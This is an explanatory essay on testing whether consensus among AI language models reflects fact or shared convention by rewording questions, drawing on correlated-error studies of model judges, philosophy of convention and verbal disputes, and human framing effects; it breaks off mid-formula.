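# Testing whether agreement between AI models reflects fact or convention by rewording the question

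## Agreement between models as evidence, and where it stops being evidence

When several AI language models give the same answer to a question, their agreement is sometimes a sign that the answer is correct. In other cases the question has no single right answer, and the models agree because they share a tendency, such as choosing the first option listed. A rewording test is a proposed way to tell these cases apart. The tester rewords the question or reorders the options, then checks whether the models still agree on the same answer.

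Such a test matters because people now rely on agreement between models. Language models grade the output of other models, filter their training data and monitor them in use. When the checking model agrees with the model under review, nobody looks further. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that agreement looks the same whether both models are right or both have made the same mistake.

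People rely on agreement mainly where they have no answer key. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, is an extreme case. Models screen the candidate answers to try to discard false ones before human reviewers check the rest. Nobody could grade the screening models on unsolved questions either, so the UQ team compared screening methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test with known answers. Research on *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems whose abilities may exceed the supervisor's, faces the same shortage of trusted grades.

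A model's own confidence is a weak substitute for an answer key, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, this signal scored 0.73 on average at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A second model therefore adds some information, but its signal is still much less reliable than an answer key.

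### One way to be right, many ways to be wrong

A *panel* is a set of models that answer the same question without communicating. Its *consensus* is the answer that most of the panel gives to one version of the question, together with the share of models that give it, such as "Canberra, nine out of ten".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the mathematical case for trusting a consensus to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered voters choosing between two options. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their votes are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if eleven such voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time.

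Agreement can be much stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers. Suppose two independent models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases. Both are wrong in 16%, but they give the same wrong answer in only a tenth of those, or 1.6% of all cases. So they agree 37.6% of the time, and when they agree they are right in 36 out of 37.6 cases, about 96%.

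If every error instead falls on one popular wrong answer, the models are still wrong together in 16% of cases, but they now give the same wrong answer each time. When the models agree, the answer they agree on is correct in 36 out of 52 cases, about 69%, which is not much better than asking one model.

Both results come from one formula. If each model has accuracy *a*, and *c* is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, then for independent models

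P(right, given agreement) = *a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)² *c*)

In the first case *c* is 0.1 and in the second it is 1. The table adds two variations. In one, the models tend to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. In the other, each model is right only 40% of the time.

| Two models that agree | Errors spread over ten wrong answers | All errors on one wrong answer |
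|---|---|---|
| 60% accuracy, independent | 96% | 69% |
| 60% accuracy, error correlation 0.5 | 94% | 63% |
| 40% accuracy, independent | 82% | 31% |

Failing on the same questions does little to weaken agreement as evidence here, as long as the models give different wrong answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence when they favor the same wrong answer. With weak models, an answer they agree on is then correct 31% of the time, compared with 40% for either model alone.

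AI safety researchers have applied the same reasoning to instructions. The forum post *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization* gives the example of someone who wants bowling balls cleared from a room and tells several slightly different AIs to "remove all spherical objects". Two propose removing the balls, a third adds the lamps, and a fourth adds human heads. The misreadings differ, so the reading that several AIs share is probably the intended one. The post concedes that several AIs could also share a misreading, which in terms of the formula means that nobody knows in advance that *c* is small.

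### What real panels have shown

Programming is a favourable case for treating agreement as evidence. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a panel of four models from different developers write programs for the 164 problems of the benchmark HumanEval+. Two correct programs can differ in every line, so Liu ran the programs on a shared set of inputs, about 25 per problem, and counted them as agreeing if their outputs were identical. All four agreed on 147 problems, and the agreed solution passed held-out tests on 95.2% of them. On the 17 problems where the panel split, the most common solution passed 52.9% of the time.

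Code is close to the "many ways to be wrong" end of the table because bugs come in many kinds, and two different bugs will seldom produce the same 25 outputs. The gap is large, although only seventeen problems were split (52.9% is nine of them). Across all 164 problems, the consensus program passed less often than the best single model (90.9% against 93.3%), but agreement was useful for showing which programs to trust before marking them. Its reliability varies with the subject. In Liu's tests, a unanimous panel was right on 99.5% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark but on only 76.9% in a graduate-level science one, where the models gave some of the same wrong answers.

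Judging is less favourable. A model that picks the better of two responses has only one way to be wrong, so any two judges who err on the same pair also agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, and they compared its verdicts with reference labels on 1,133 pairs of responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. To express the cost, they used a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges:

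*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average error correlation. Ten judges came out at about 3.5. The figure describes how much the average vote would vary, and does not mean that three or four judges could do the work of ten. But anyone who counts ten votes as ten pieces of evidence will be overconfident. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, a test that treated the votes as independent declared one system significantly better than another, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

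More capable judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose the reference answer 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, their three votes count as 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was still right on 93% of pairs, but the second and third votes added little evidence for its verdicts.

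Other measurements also show that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Choosing models from different families helped little when Gorbett and colleagues tried it. They read true-or-false verdicts from the models' internal activity and found that pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because the models' individual error rates would produce much of that overlap even if their errors were independent.

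A longer list of options does not guarantee that wrong answers will be spread across them, either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As a rough guide, using 0.87 for *c* in the two-model example gives 72%, near the worst case. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on that benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

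### Questions with nothing to be right about

Each of these studies needed an answer key at some point. Liu needed software tests to count errors, and Hossain and colleagues needed reference labels. Jury theorems likewise apply only to decisions that can be factually correct or incorrect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "correctness-apt". Judgments of taste may not qualify. Other questions are too ambiguous to have one standard of correctness. For example, "who should be president?" could mean who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

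When a question has no right answer, the accuracy *a* in the formula is undefined. Agreement is weak evidence when models share a popular error, but here it is not evidence at all, because there is no correct answer to support. The models may still agree as strongly as they do on a sum, so a reader who sees only that nine out of ten agreed cannot tell whether the question has a right answer.

Such agreement must come from another source, which jury theorists call common causes. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but shared evidence, concepts and language can still push their votes the same way. On a factual question, these influences work alongside what each voter knows of the facts, but where there is no fact, they can produce the whole consensus.

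*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports an experiment that used 50 different prompts to ask language models for a coin flip. Every model leaned towards heads. A fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, so if a panel of these models agreed on "heads", the agreement would reflect a shared leaning. The question is *convention-bound*, meaning that its answer depends on a rule, definition or choice when another would have worked just as well.

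### Asking the question another way

People lean towards heads too, and a small experiment traced this to wording. *Heads or tails?* (2014), by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and her colleagues, reports that about 80% of people start with heads when they imagine a series of tosses. The researchers suspected that this was because the stock phrase "heads or tails" names heads first, so they varied the instructions. According to The New Republic's *The Science of Explaining Heads or Tails*, 87% of people told to "enter H for Heads" predicted heads on the first toss, while 69% of those told to "enter T for Tails" predicted tails. When the imaginary coin had a purple side and an orange side, between 80% and 92% chose whichever colour the description named first.

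People propose this check for AI models, with a panel of models in place of the volunteers. A *wording* is one way of putting a question, including the order of the options, their labels and the format of the answer. A *rewording* is a change of wording meant to leave the question, and its correct answer if it has one, unchanged. A *reversal* occurs when the consensus differs between two wordings by more than sampling noise explains. The swing from 87% for heads to 69% for tails is a reversal. *Survival* means that the consensus stays the same across all the rewordings tried. If you asked some people who know Australia whether its capital is Canberra or Sydney, and others whether it is Sydney or Canberra, you would expect Canberra to survive.

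A rewording meant to keep the meaning of a request can still change it. The forum post about bowling balls also suggests putting the request in several forms: "remove all round objects", "remove all circular objects" and "remove all sport utilities". The last covers a tennis racket and leaves out a globe. If the AIs changed their plans in response, they would be following a different instruction, and the change would not show whether their first agreement was sound.

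The qualifier "all the rewordings tried" also limits the conclusion, because agreement that survives those rewordings may not survive others. In one version of the coin experiment, the instructions mentioned neither heads nor tails and asked people to predict each toss. The New Republic reports that 82% still began with heads. A tester who had tried only that rewording would have recorded that the agreement survived, even though heads was never the right answer.

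## What makes a question factual or conventional

Philosophers use "conventional" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it often just means "usual". Most start from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which sets out to explain how people can follow a shared rule that nobody agreed on. Language is the standard puzzle because, as Bertrand Russell pointed out, the first speakers could hardly have agreed on what to call a cow before they had a language.

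For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people keep to because others do, where another regularity would have served as well. If everyone else in a country drives on the right, each driver has a good reason to drive on the right too. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it, and Sweden switched from left to right in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition. A regularity *R* is a convention among people who repeatedly face some situation if

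1. everyone follows *R*;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants *R* to be universal, provided that all or all but one follow it;
5. everyone would want some alternative, *R′*, to be universal if all or all but one followed that instead.

Nobody can follow *R* and *R′* at once, and all five conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Everyone sleeps, but sleeping is not a convention, because nothing else people could do would serve as well.

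Critics have attacked nearly every part of this definition. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their way of speaking is surely still a convention. If Burge is right, a person can give an answer that rests on a convention without knowing that it does. Others doubt that there is a sharp line between what is conventional and what isn't. Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional".

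Lewis's definition of convention fits a panel of models badly. A request for a coin flip gives the models no reason to match one another, so their leaning towards heads is a shared habit rather than a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) would relax the definition so that a single person can have conventions, meaning arbitrary patterns that coordinate the person's past and future selves, such as always hanging the keys on the same hook. Even under that definition, a leaning towards heads is not a convention, because it coordinates nothing. Calling a question convention-bound therefore describes the question and does not explain why the models agree. A *factual question* is one whose correct answer does not depend on which of several equally good rules, definitions or choices people adopt in answering it.

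### Five kinds of question

Some questions ask for an **arbitrary pick**. "Name a number from 1 to 10" has ten acceptable answers, and nobody gains by matching someone else's answer. The coin flip is another example.

The answers to some questions depend on a choice of definition. Textbooks called Pluto a planet until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excludes it. Some mathematicians count zero as a natural number and others start at one. Schools in most English-speaking countries teach that there are seven continents, while many in Latin America count the Americas as one and so teach fewer. People in these cases agree about Pluto's orbit, the properties of zero and where the land is. Once someone fixes the definition, though, an answer can be wrong.

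**A choice between equally stable joint outcomes.** Two people want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and they cannot talk beforehand. Each cares only about meeting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their payoffs as follows, with the first person's payoff first in each pair:

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

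If two people want to meet and both go to Luigi's, neither would gain by going to Fabio's alone, and the same is true in reverse if both go to Fabio's. Lewis's example came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls. Either the original caller or the other person could ring back, and each rule worked if both people followed it. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* points out that a recurring problem of this sort always has at least two possible conventions, at most one of which becomes the actual convention. In such problems, each person has a reason to choose whatever the other is likely to choose, whereas an arbitrary pick carries no reward for matching.

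Questions that call for a **value or preference judgment** include "Is sushi delicious?" and "Is it wrong to eat meat?", though these two may turn out to be very different.

"Which side of the road do people in Britain drive on?" is a factual question about a convention. People in Britain could have settled on the right, but they drive on the left, so "on the right" is a wrong answer. Answering "Which side should drivers use in a newly founded country?" instead means choosing between everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. Money and property also depend on convention, yet few philosophers would deny that a claim about who owns a house is true or false.

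A person's own judgment is easily confused with a fact about what a group holds. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, separated the two by asking respondents whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. They put both questions to 35 language models for 4,407 statements, and to 2,046 people for 50 of those statements each. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus rejected it but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. On average, a model's two answers differed for about one statement in ten. A tester who asks a model only "is this true?" cannot be sure which of the two questions it has answered.

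### Where value judgments belong

Philosophers have long disputed whether moral judgments rest on convention. Gilbert Harman held that moral truths result from the conventions of a society, and that a moral claim is true only relative to some such standard. One society regards infanticide with horror while another treats it as routine, and on Harman's view there is no further standard for judging either to be mistaken.

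A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever people think or agree on, rejects the comparison with driving. On this view, a society that practises infanticide has made a terrible mistake, while a country that drives on the left has chosen as well as one that drives on the right. If the realist is right, whether infanticide is wrong is a factual question even though people disagree about it, because the alternatives are not equally good. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, cites psychological research that found a strong tendency in ordinary thought to treat moral questions as objective, as the realist does.

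A convention in Lewis's sense is a practice people follow on condition that others do, such as driving on the right. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts may still deny that morality is a convention of this kind, because most people who oppose torture would oppose it even if others did not.

Questions of taste seem a better example of questions without a right answer, but they are not obviously conventional either, because people don't find sushi delicious in order to match other diners. For these reasons value judgments need their own category, which is also where the philosophical tests below give their least certain results.

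### Does someone have to be wrong?

Crispin Wright proposed a test based on disagreement. Suppose two diners agree to leave a 12 percent tip and then arrive at different sums. At least one of them has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether the sushi was delicious, it is much less clear that either is mistaken. Wright says that a subject exerts *cognitive command* when we can know, without looking into the particular dispute, that any disagreement about it involves some cognitive shortcoming. *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (Wright 1994) excludes disagreements due to vagueness from this condition.

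Which side of the road Britain drives on is a factual question, since anyone who says "the right" has been misinformed or has misremembered. A request to pick an arbitrary number is not, because a person who says "seven" and a person who says "four" don't disagree about anything. If two people trying to meet for dinner go to different restaurants, each may have mispredicted the other, but neither was wrong about which restaurant to prefer, because there was no reason to prefer either. Whether "Is Pluto a planet?" is a factual question depends on how it is worded. If two people both mean to use the International Astronomical Union's definition and give different answers, one of them is wrong. If each is free to choose a definition, both may know all the facts about Pluto and still answer differently.

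When all the models on a panel agree, a tester can ask whether another model would have been mistaken to disagree. A model that named Sydney as Australia's capital would be mistaken, but one that answered "tails" when asked to choose heads or tails would not.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected that every dispute passes Wright's test. Suppose one person believes that rhubarb is disgusting and another believes that it is delicious. Rhubarb cannot be both, so the two beliefs are not both true, and it seems to follow that someone has made a mistake.

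Wright replied that the last step assumes the point in dispute, which is whether each belief is definitely true or definitely untrue. Without that assumption, the fact that the beliefs are not both true does not show that one of them in particular is untrue. Wright compared the dispute to one over a shade on the border between red and purple. Either description is permissible, but Williamson's argument, if sound, would show that one of two people who described the shade differently must be wrong.

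A related argument is harder to answer. Wright calls it the Simple Deduction, and it goes back to Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek. It starts by assuming that you think sushi is delicious, I deny it, and neither of us is mistaken.

1. Suppose that sushi is delicious. Then I am mistaken, which contradicts the assumption.
2. So it is not the case that sushi is delicious.
3. But then you are mistaken, which also contradicts the assumption.

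So our disagreement cannot be faultless. For years Wright answered that this does not show that one of us in particular is at fault. By 2021 he thought that answer incomplete, because each of us must still regard the other as mistaken, but people who disagree about food often say "your opinion is as good as mine" and mean it. He now proposes that calling an opinion about taste "false" only records one's disagreement with it, without suggesting fault. This requires "true" and "false" to have a weaker meaning in matters of taste than in arithmetic, which many philosophers do not accept.

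Two further objections matter more to anyone who wants to use the test. One is that people can disagree about a fact even when neither has reasoned badly. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends the possibility that two people with the same information and standards could disagree without any fault in their reasoning, though only one of them is right. Wright had considered two scientists who reach conflicting theories by good scientific method. If there is a fact that one of them has missed, Wright counts merely holding an untrue opinion as a shortcoming. But then the tester has to decide whether there is a fact before deciding whether anyone has fallen short.

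Simon Blackburn raised the same difficulty about morals in a passage quoted in Wright's *Comrades against Quietism* (1998). He doubts that anyone can tell whether a moral disagreement shows a cognitive defect without first asking whether it instead shows a failure of imagination or sympathy. A realist and Harman would each apply the cognitive command test to infanticide and reach the conclusion they already held. The test therefore helps to state their disagreement but will not settle it.

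### Taking the disputed word away

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish these two meanings.

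In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers turned this observation into a procedure called the method of elimination. It starts with a sentence that two people disagree about and a word in it that may be causing the dispute.

1. Forbid the use of the word.
2. Look for a sentence, in the remaining vocabulary, that the two people still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, with one exception discussed below.

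Restating a question without the disputed word can help show whether it is factual or conventional. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer will still disagree without the word "murderer", for instance about whether he cut his ex-wife's throat. But two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet". Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, gives the same advice and calls it making a word taboo.

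Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones. In the dispute over whether zero is a natural number, we can define the natural₁ numbers as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the natural₂ numbers as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Everyone agrees that zero is a natural₂ number and not a natural₁ number, so the dispute disappears.

By contrast, the question about Britain can still be asked without the words "left" and "right". We can ask whether a northbound car in Leeds keeps to the western side of the road. It does, so anyone who thought that Britain drives on the right is still wrong. The method is of little use for an arbitrary pick or a choice of restaurant, because the difficulty in those cases doesn't come from a word.

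The method can fail for value judgments because of what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", forbidding it would leave speakers unable to state a moral disagreement, but that would not show that the disagreement was about the word. English has more moral words, so the method can go further. Two people who argue about whether an act was "murder" may find that they disagree about whether it was wrong. If they then remove "wrong", "ought" and every other word that serves the same purpose, they may have no way left to state the disagreement. Chalmers thinks that this happens only with a few especially basic concepts. A moral realist will say that "good" is one of them, so the method cannot show that a moral dispute is merely verbal.

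Even for ordinary words, the method requires judgment. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should use the definition that is most useful for science. That dispute is real, and it remains when the word "planet" is removed. Chalmers sets it aside because it bears on Pluto only through what "planet" should mean. Deciding when to set a dispute aside this way requires some prior sense of what a verbal dispute is, and Chalmers does not present the method as a mechanical procedure.

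W. V. Quine doubted more generally that the line between what is true by definition and what is true of the world stays fixed as knowledge grows. His ally Hilary Putnam used kinetic energy to show how a definition can later become an error. Newtonian physicists treated "kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity" as a definition, but it is false in Einstein's physics.

Chalmers notes that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. If two people agree about the man's path but one thinks the animal was a mouse, their argument over "the man went round the squirrel" is a factual one about the animal. So a tester cannot classify a question from its wording alone, and has to know what the models already agree about.

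Agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal. Two models might both say that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. If one takes free will to mean the ability to do what one wants, and the other takes it to mean being the ultimate source of one's choices, they are answering different questions. Counting matching answers would record a consensus, but rewording the question without the phrase "free will" would reveal the difference.

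### What stays the same under another description

The idea closest to a rewording test comes from mathematics and physics. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote, "Objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms." An automorphism rearranges the members of a structure while preserving all the relations among them. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) pairs Weyl's sentence with a similar statement by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described objectivity as invariance under transformations.

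A small example shows how this works. Three towns, Ash, Birch and Cedar, lie along a straight road at equal distances, and the structure records only how far apart they are. Turning the map round exchanges Ash and Cedar and leaves every distance unchanged, so it is an automorphism. Birch is the middle town whichever way round the map is. Ash is the first town on one map and the last on the other. Being in the middle therefore counts as objective, and being first does not. In symbols, a property *Q* is objective relative to a structure *O* if

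*f*(*Q*) = *Q* for every automorphism *f* of *O*

where *Q* stands for the set of things that have the property. With *f* as the exchange of Ash and Cedar, *f*({Birch}) = {Birch}, but *f*({Ash}) = {Cedar}.

The restaurant problem has the same symmetry. Exchanging the names "Luigi's" and "Fabio's" throughout the payoff table leaves it unchanged. "Go where the other person goes" is good advice under both descriptions, while "go to Luigi's" becomes "go to Fabio's". A request for an arbitrary number has a similar symmetry, since nothing in it favours one number over another. The new definition of "planet" changed the number of planets from nine to eight but did not change Pluto's mass. British drivers use the same side of the road whether one describes it in English, in French or by compass directions.

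Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, invariance, and convention*, argue that a description can depend on a convention and still be objective. A physicist has to choose a frame of reference before assigning coordinates to anything, and another frame would have worked as well. Physicists who choose different frames can still agree on whatever is the same in all frames. Likewise, giving a height in feet or metres requires a choice of unit, but the height is the same in either unit.

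Whether a value judgment is factual or conventional also depends on which descriptions one accepts as equally good. If any diner can be swapped for any other, the truth of "sushi is delicious" can change with the diner. A moral realist would not allow the same swap between people judging infanticide, because on that view some people judge such matters better than others.

The main objection to invariance is that what counts as invariant depends on what one chooses to put into the structure. Sebastian Lutz and Stephan Hartmann make this objection in their contribution to Nounou, Dorato and colleagues' *A new perspective on objectivity and conventionalism* (2010), a symposium on Debs and Redhead's book. If we add a direction of travel to the map of the three towns, for example, turning the map round is no longer an automorphism. Ash is then the first town in every permitted description, so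 being first becomes objective. One can make almost any property objective in the same way.

The structure can also leave out too much. Suppose Ash has a harbour and Cedar has none, but the structure records only distances. Exchanging the two towns then moves the harbour, so the fact that Ash has a harbour fails the test. Debs and Redhead reply to such worries by requiring that the permitted changes correspond to real differences of perspective and prove fruitful in other problems. Lutz and Hartmann answer that this makes objectivity relative to the chosen structure, and so does not establish that anything holds independently of observers.

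The opposite mistake is to test with changes that could not have affected the answer. A person's opinion of sushi stays the same when somebody repaints a bus in another city, but that does not make the opinion objective.

Both problems also apply to rewording, where an answer survives if it stays the same under the rewordings tried. If a tester replaces "large" with "big" and the models still agree on the same answer, the tester learns very little. A rewording can also change the question, as "sport utilities" did in the bowling-ball example. Someone has to decide which wordings are equally good ways of asking the same question, and they can't decide this from the answers alone.

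### What different changes should do

These distinctions lead to different predictions for four kinds of change: a paraphrase in the same language, a translation, a stated definition and an incentive to match other people's answers. The predictions apply to someone who understands the question and has a settled view where one is needed. Models often don't meet these conditions, so a reversed answer does not by itself show that a question is convention-bound.

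Paraphrasing a question cannot distinguish a factual answer from one that depends on a choice of definition, because it should change neither. The answer to whether Pluto is a planet, for example, should stay the same as long as the word "planet" remains. Stating a definition in the question can distinguish them, because "Using the 2006 definition, is Pluto a planet?" and "Using the definition in a 1990 textbook, is Pluto a planet?" should get different answers, while no definition of "planet" changes Pluto's mass. Translation may also change an answer that depends on a definition, if speakers of the two languages usually learn different definitions, as with continents.

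A judgment of taste should stay the same under rewording for a different reason. Wright points out that unstable reactions undermine the right to make such a judgment. Someone who enjoys bridge on some evenings and is bored by it on others, for no clear reason, can say "I am enjoying this game" but should not say "bridge is fun". Similarly, if a model calls sushi delicious under one wording of a question and unpleasant under an equivalent one, neither answer deserves much weight, even as an expression of taste.

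An incentive to match others matters most when nothing else favors one answer over another. Someone asked to name a number has no reason to choose or avoid 7, but someone who wins a prize for matching a stranger should pick the number that seems most likely to occur to both of them. The restaurant question already includes this incentive. An incentive to match gives nobody a reason to change their mind about a fact or a moral question, although it may change what they say.

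| Question | Paraphrase | Translation | Stated definition | Incentive to match others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pick: name a number from 1 to 10 | Free to move | Free to move | Should not move | Should move towards a number that stands out |
| Choice of definition: is Pluto a planet? | Should not move while "planet" remains | May move if usual definitions differ | Should follow the definition | May move towards the most familiar definition |
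| Equally stable joint outcomes: Luigi's or Fabio's? | Free to move, unless it makes one option stand out for both people | Free to move, with the same exception | Should not move | Already present; removing it leaves an arbitrary pick |
| Value or preference: is sushi delicious? Is infanticide wrong? | Should not move | Should not move for the same judge | May move if it supplies a standard; a moral realist would say it changes the question | Should not move the judgment, but may move the reported answer |
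| Fact about a convention: which side does Britain drive on? | Should not move | Should not move | Should not move, unless it changes what the question means | Should not move the belief, but may move the reported answer |

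## Framing effects in people and their replication in language models

A person with a settled preference should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question, but people often don't. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

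| | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Loss wording (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die, so the two rows appear to offer the same pair of programs. The sure option and the gamble also save the same number of people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. Yet the consensus reversed, with most people preferring the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by describing the same options or facts differently, for example as gains or as losses. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and philosophers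 have since used such results to question whether moral intuitions are reliable.

A person can prefer either saving 200 people for certain or gambling without being mistaken. Tversky and Kahneman objected only to switching between the two when the same options are reworded. In their view, rational choice requires preferences to stay stable when the wording changes. They compared this to viewing two mountains from different places, which should not change which one looks taller.

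Their explanation, *prospect theory*, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit matters less. Gaining $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than gaining $120 instead of $110. To see how this produces the reversal, suppose that saving *x* people has a value of √*x* and losing *x* people has a value of −√*x*. Under the gain wording, the sure option is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. Under the loss wording, the sure option is worth −√400 = −20, while the gamble is worth two thirds of −√600, or about −16.3. The sure option therefore looks better to someone thinking about lives saved, and the gamble looks better to the same person thinking about deaths. (The full theory also makes losses weigh more than gains and adjusts the probabilities.)

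Preferences of this kind can also cost money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The two popular choices combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair. The question had a right answer, but the consensus shifted to it only after the experimenters did the addition.

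### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

A reversal reveals an inconsistency only if both wordings ask the same question. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. Speakers have reasons for choosing one wording over another, and listeners can learn from that choice.

The overview *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team that has succeeded in 30 of its 50 projects. A colleague who thinks highly of the team is more likely to say that it succeeds 60% of the time, and one who thinks poorly of it is more likely to say that it fails 40% of the time. A manager who hears the success rate therefore learns something about the speaker's opinion, which is a reason to give the team more money. In experiments, people do give a team more money when they read its success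 rate rather than its failure rate.

Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. They argue that two wordings must get the same response only if they are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of wording. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is "75% lean" than when it is "25% fat". The "lean" label may suggest that the beef is leaner than usual, and the "fat" label that it is fattier than usual. *Framing Effects* leaves open whether leakage also explains choices between a sure option and a gamble, such as the disease problem.

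Taking such hints may serve people well in ordinary conversation. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* points out that someone who violates a rational norm in a contrived experiment may still choose well in everyday life. The same could be true of a language model trained on human writing. A user who asks about a treatment's failure rate may be more worried than one who asks about its success rate, so a model that answers the first user more cautiously has not necessarily contradicted itself.

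The psychologist David Mandel argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that the two sure options in the disease problem are equivalent only if readers take each number to be exact. The statement "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, some of whom might also survive. When Mandel asked people how they read the number in a similar problem about a war zone, 64% chose "at least".

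On that reading, the sure option saves 200 people or more under the gain wording and 200 or fewer under the loss wording. The gamble saves 200 on average under both, so it makes sense to prefer the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Participants who read the number as exact showed no framing effect.

Adding the word "exactly" to the problem should then remove the effect, but the evidence for this is weak. Mandel tried it in an experiment that Simmons and Nelson (2013) reviewed in *Exactly*. With the usual wording, 58% of people chose the sure option when outcomes were described as gains and 26% when they were described as losses. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%. The gap was half as large, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment using "exactly" with about 98 people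 in each group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in a classroom version, where 63% of students chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested the role of missing information more systematically. The description of an option can mention only its good side, only its bad side, or both. With two options and two frames this gives 18 combinations, which DeKay tested on 1,697 people. An earlier model by DeKay and a colleague gives a description +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. It then predicts how attractive the gamble will be:

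preference for the gamble = score of the gamble − score of the sure option

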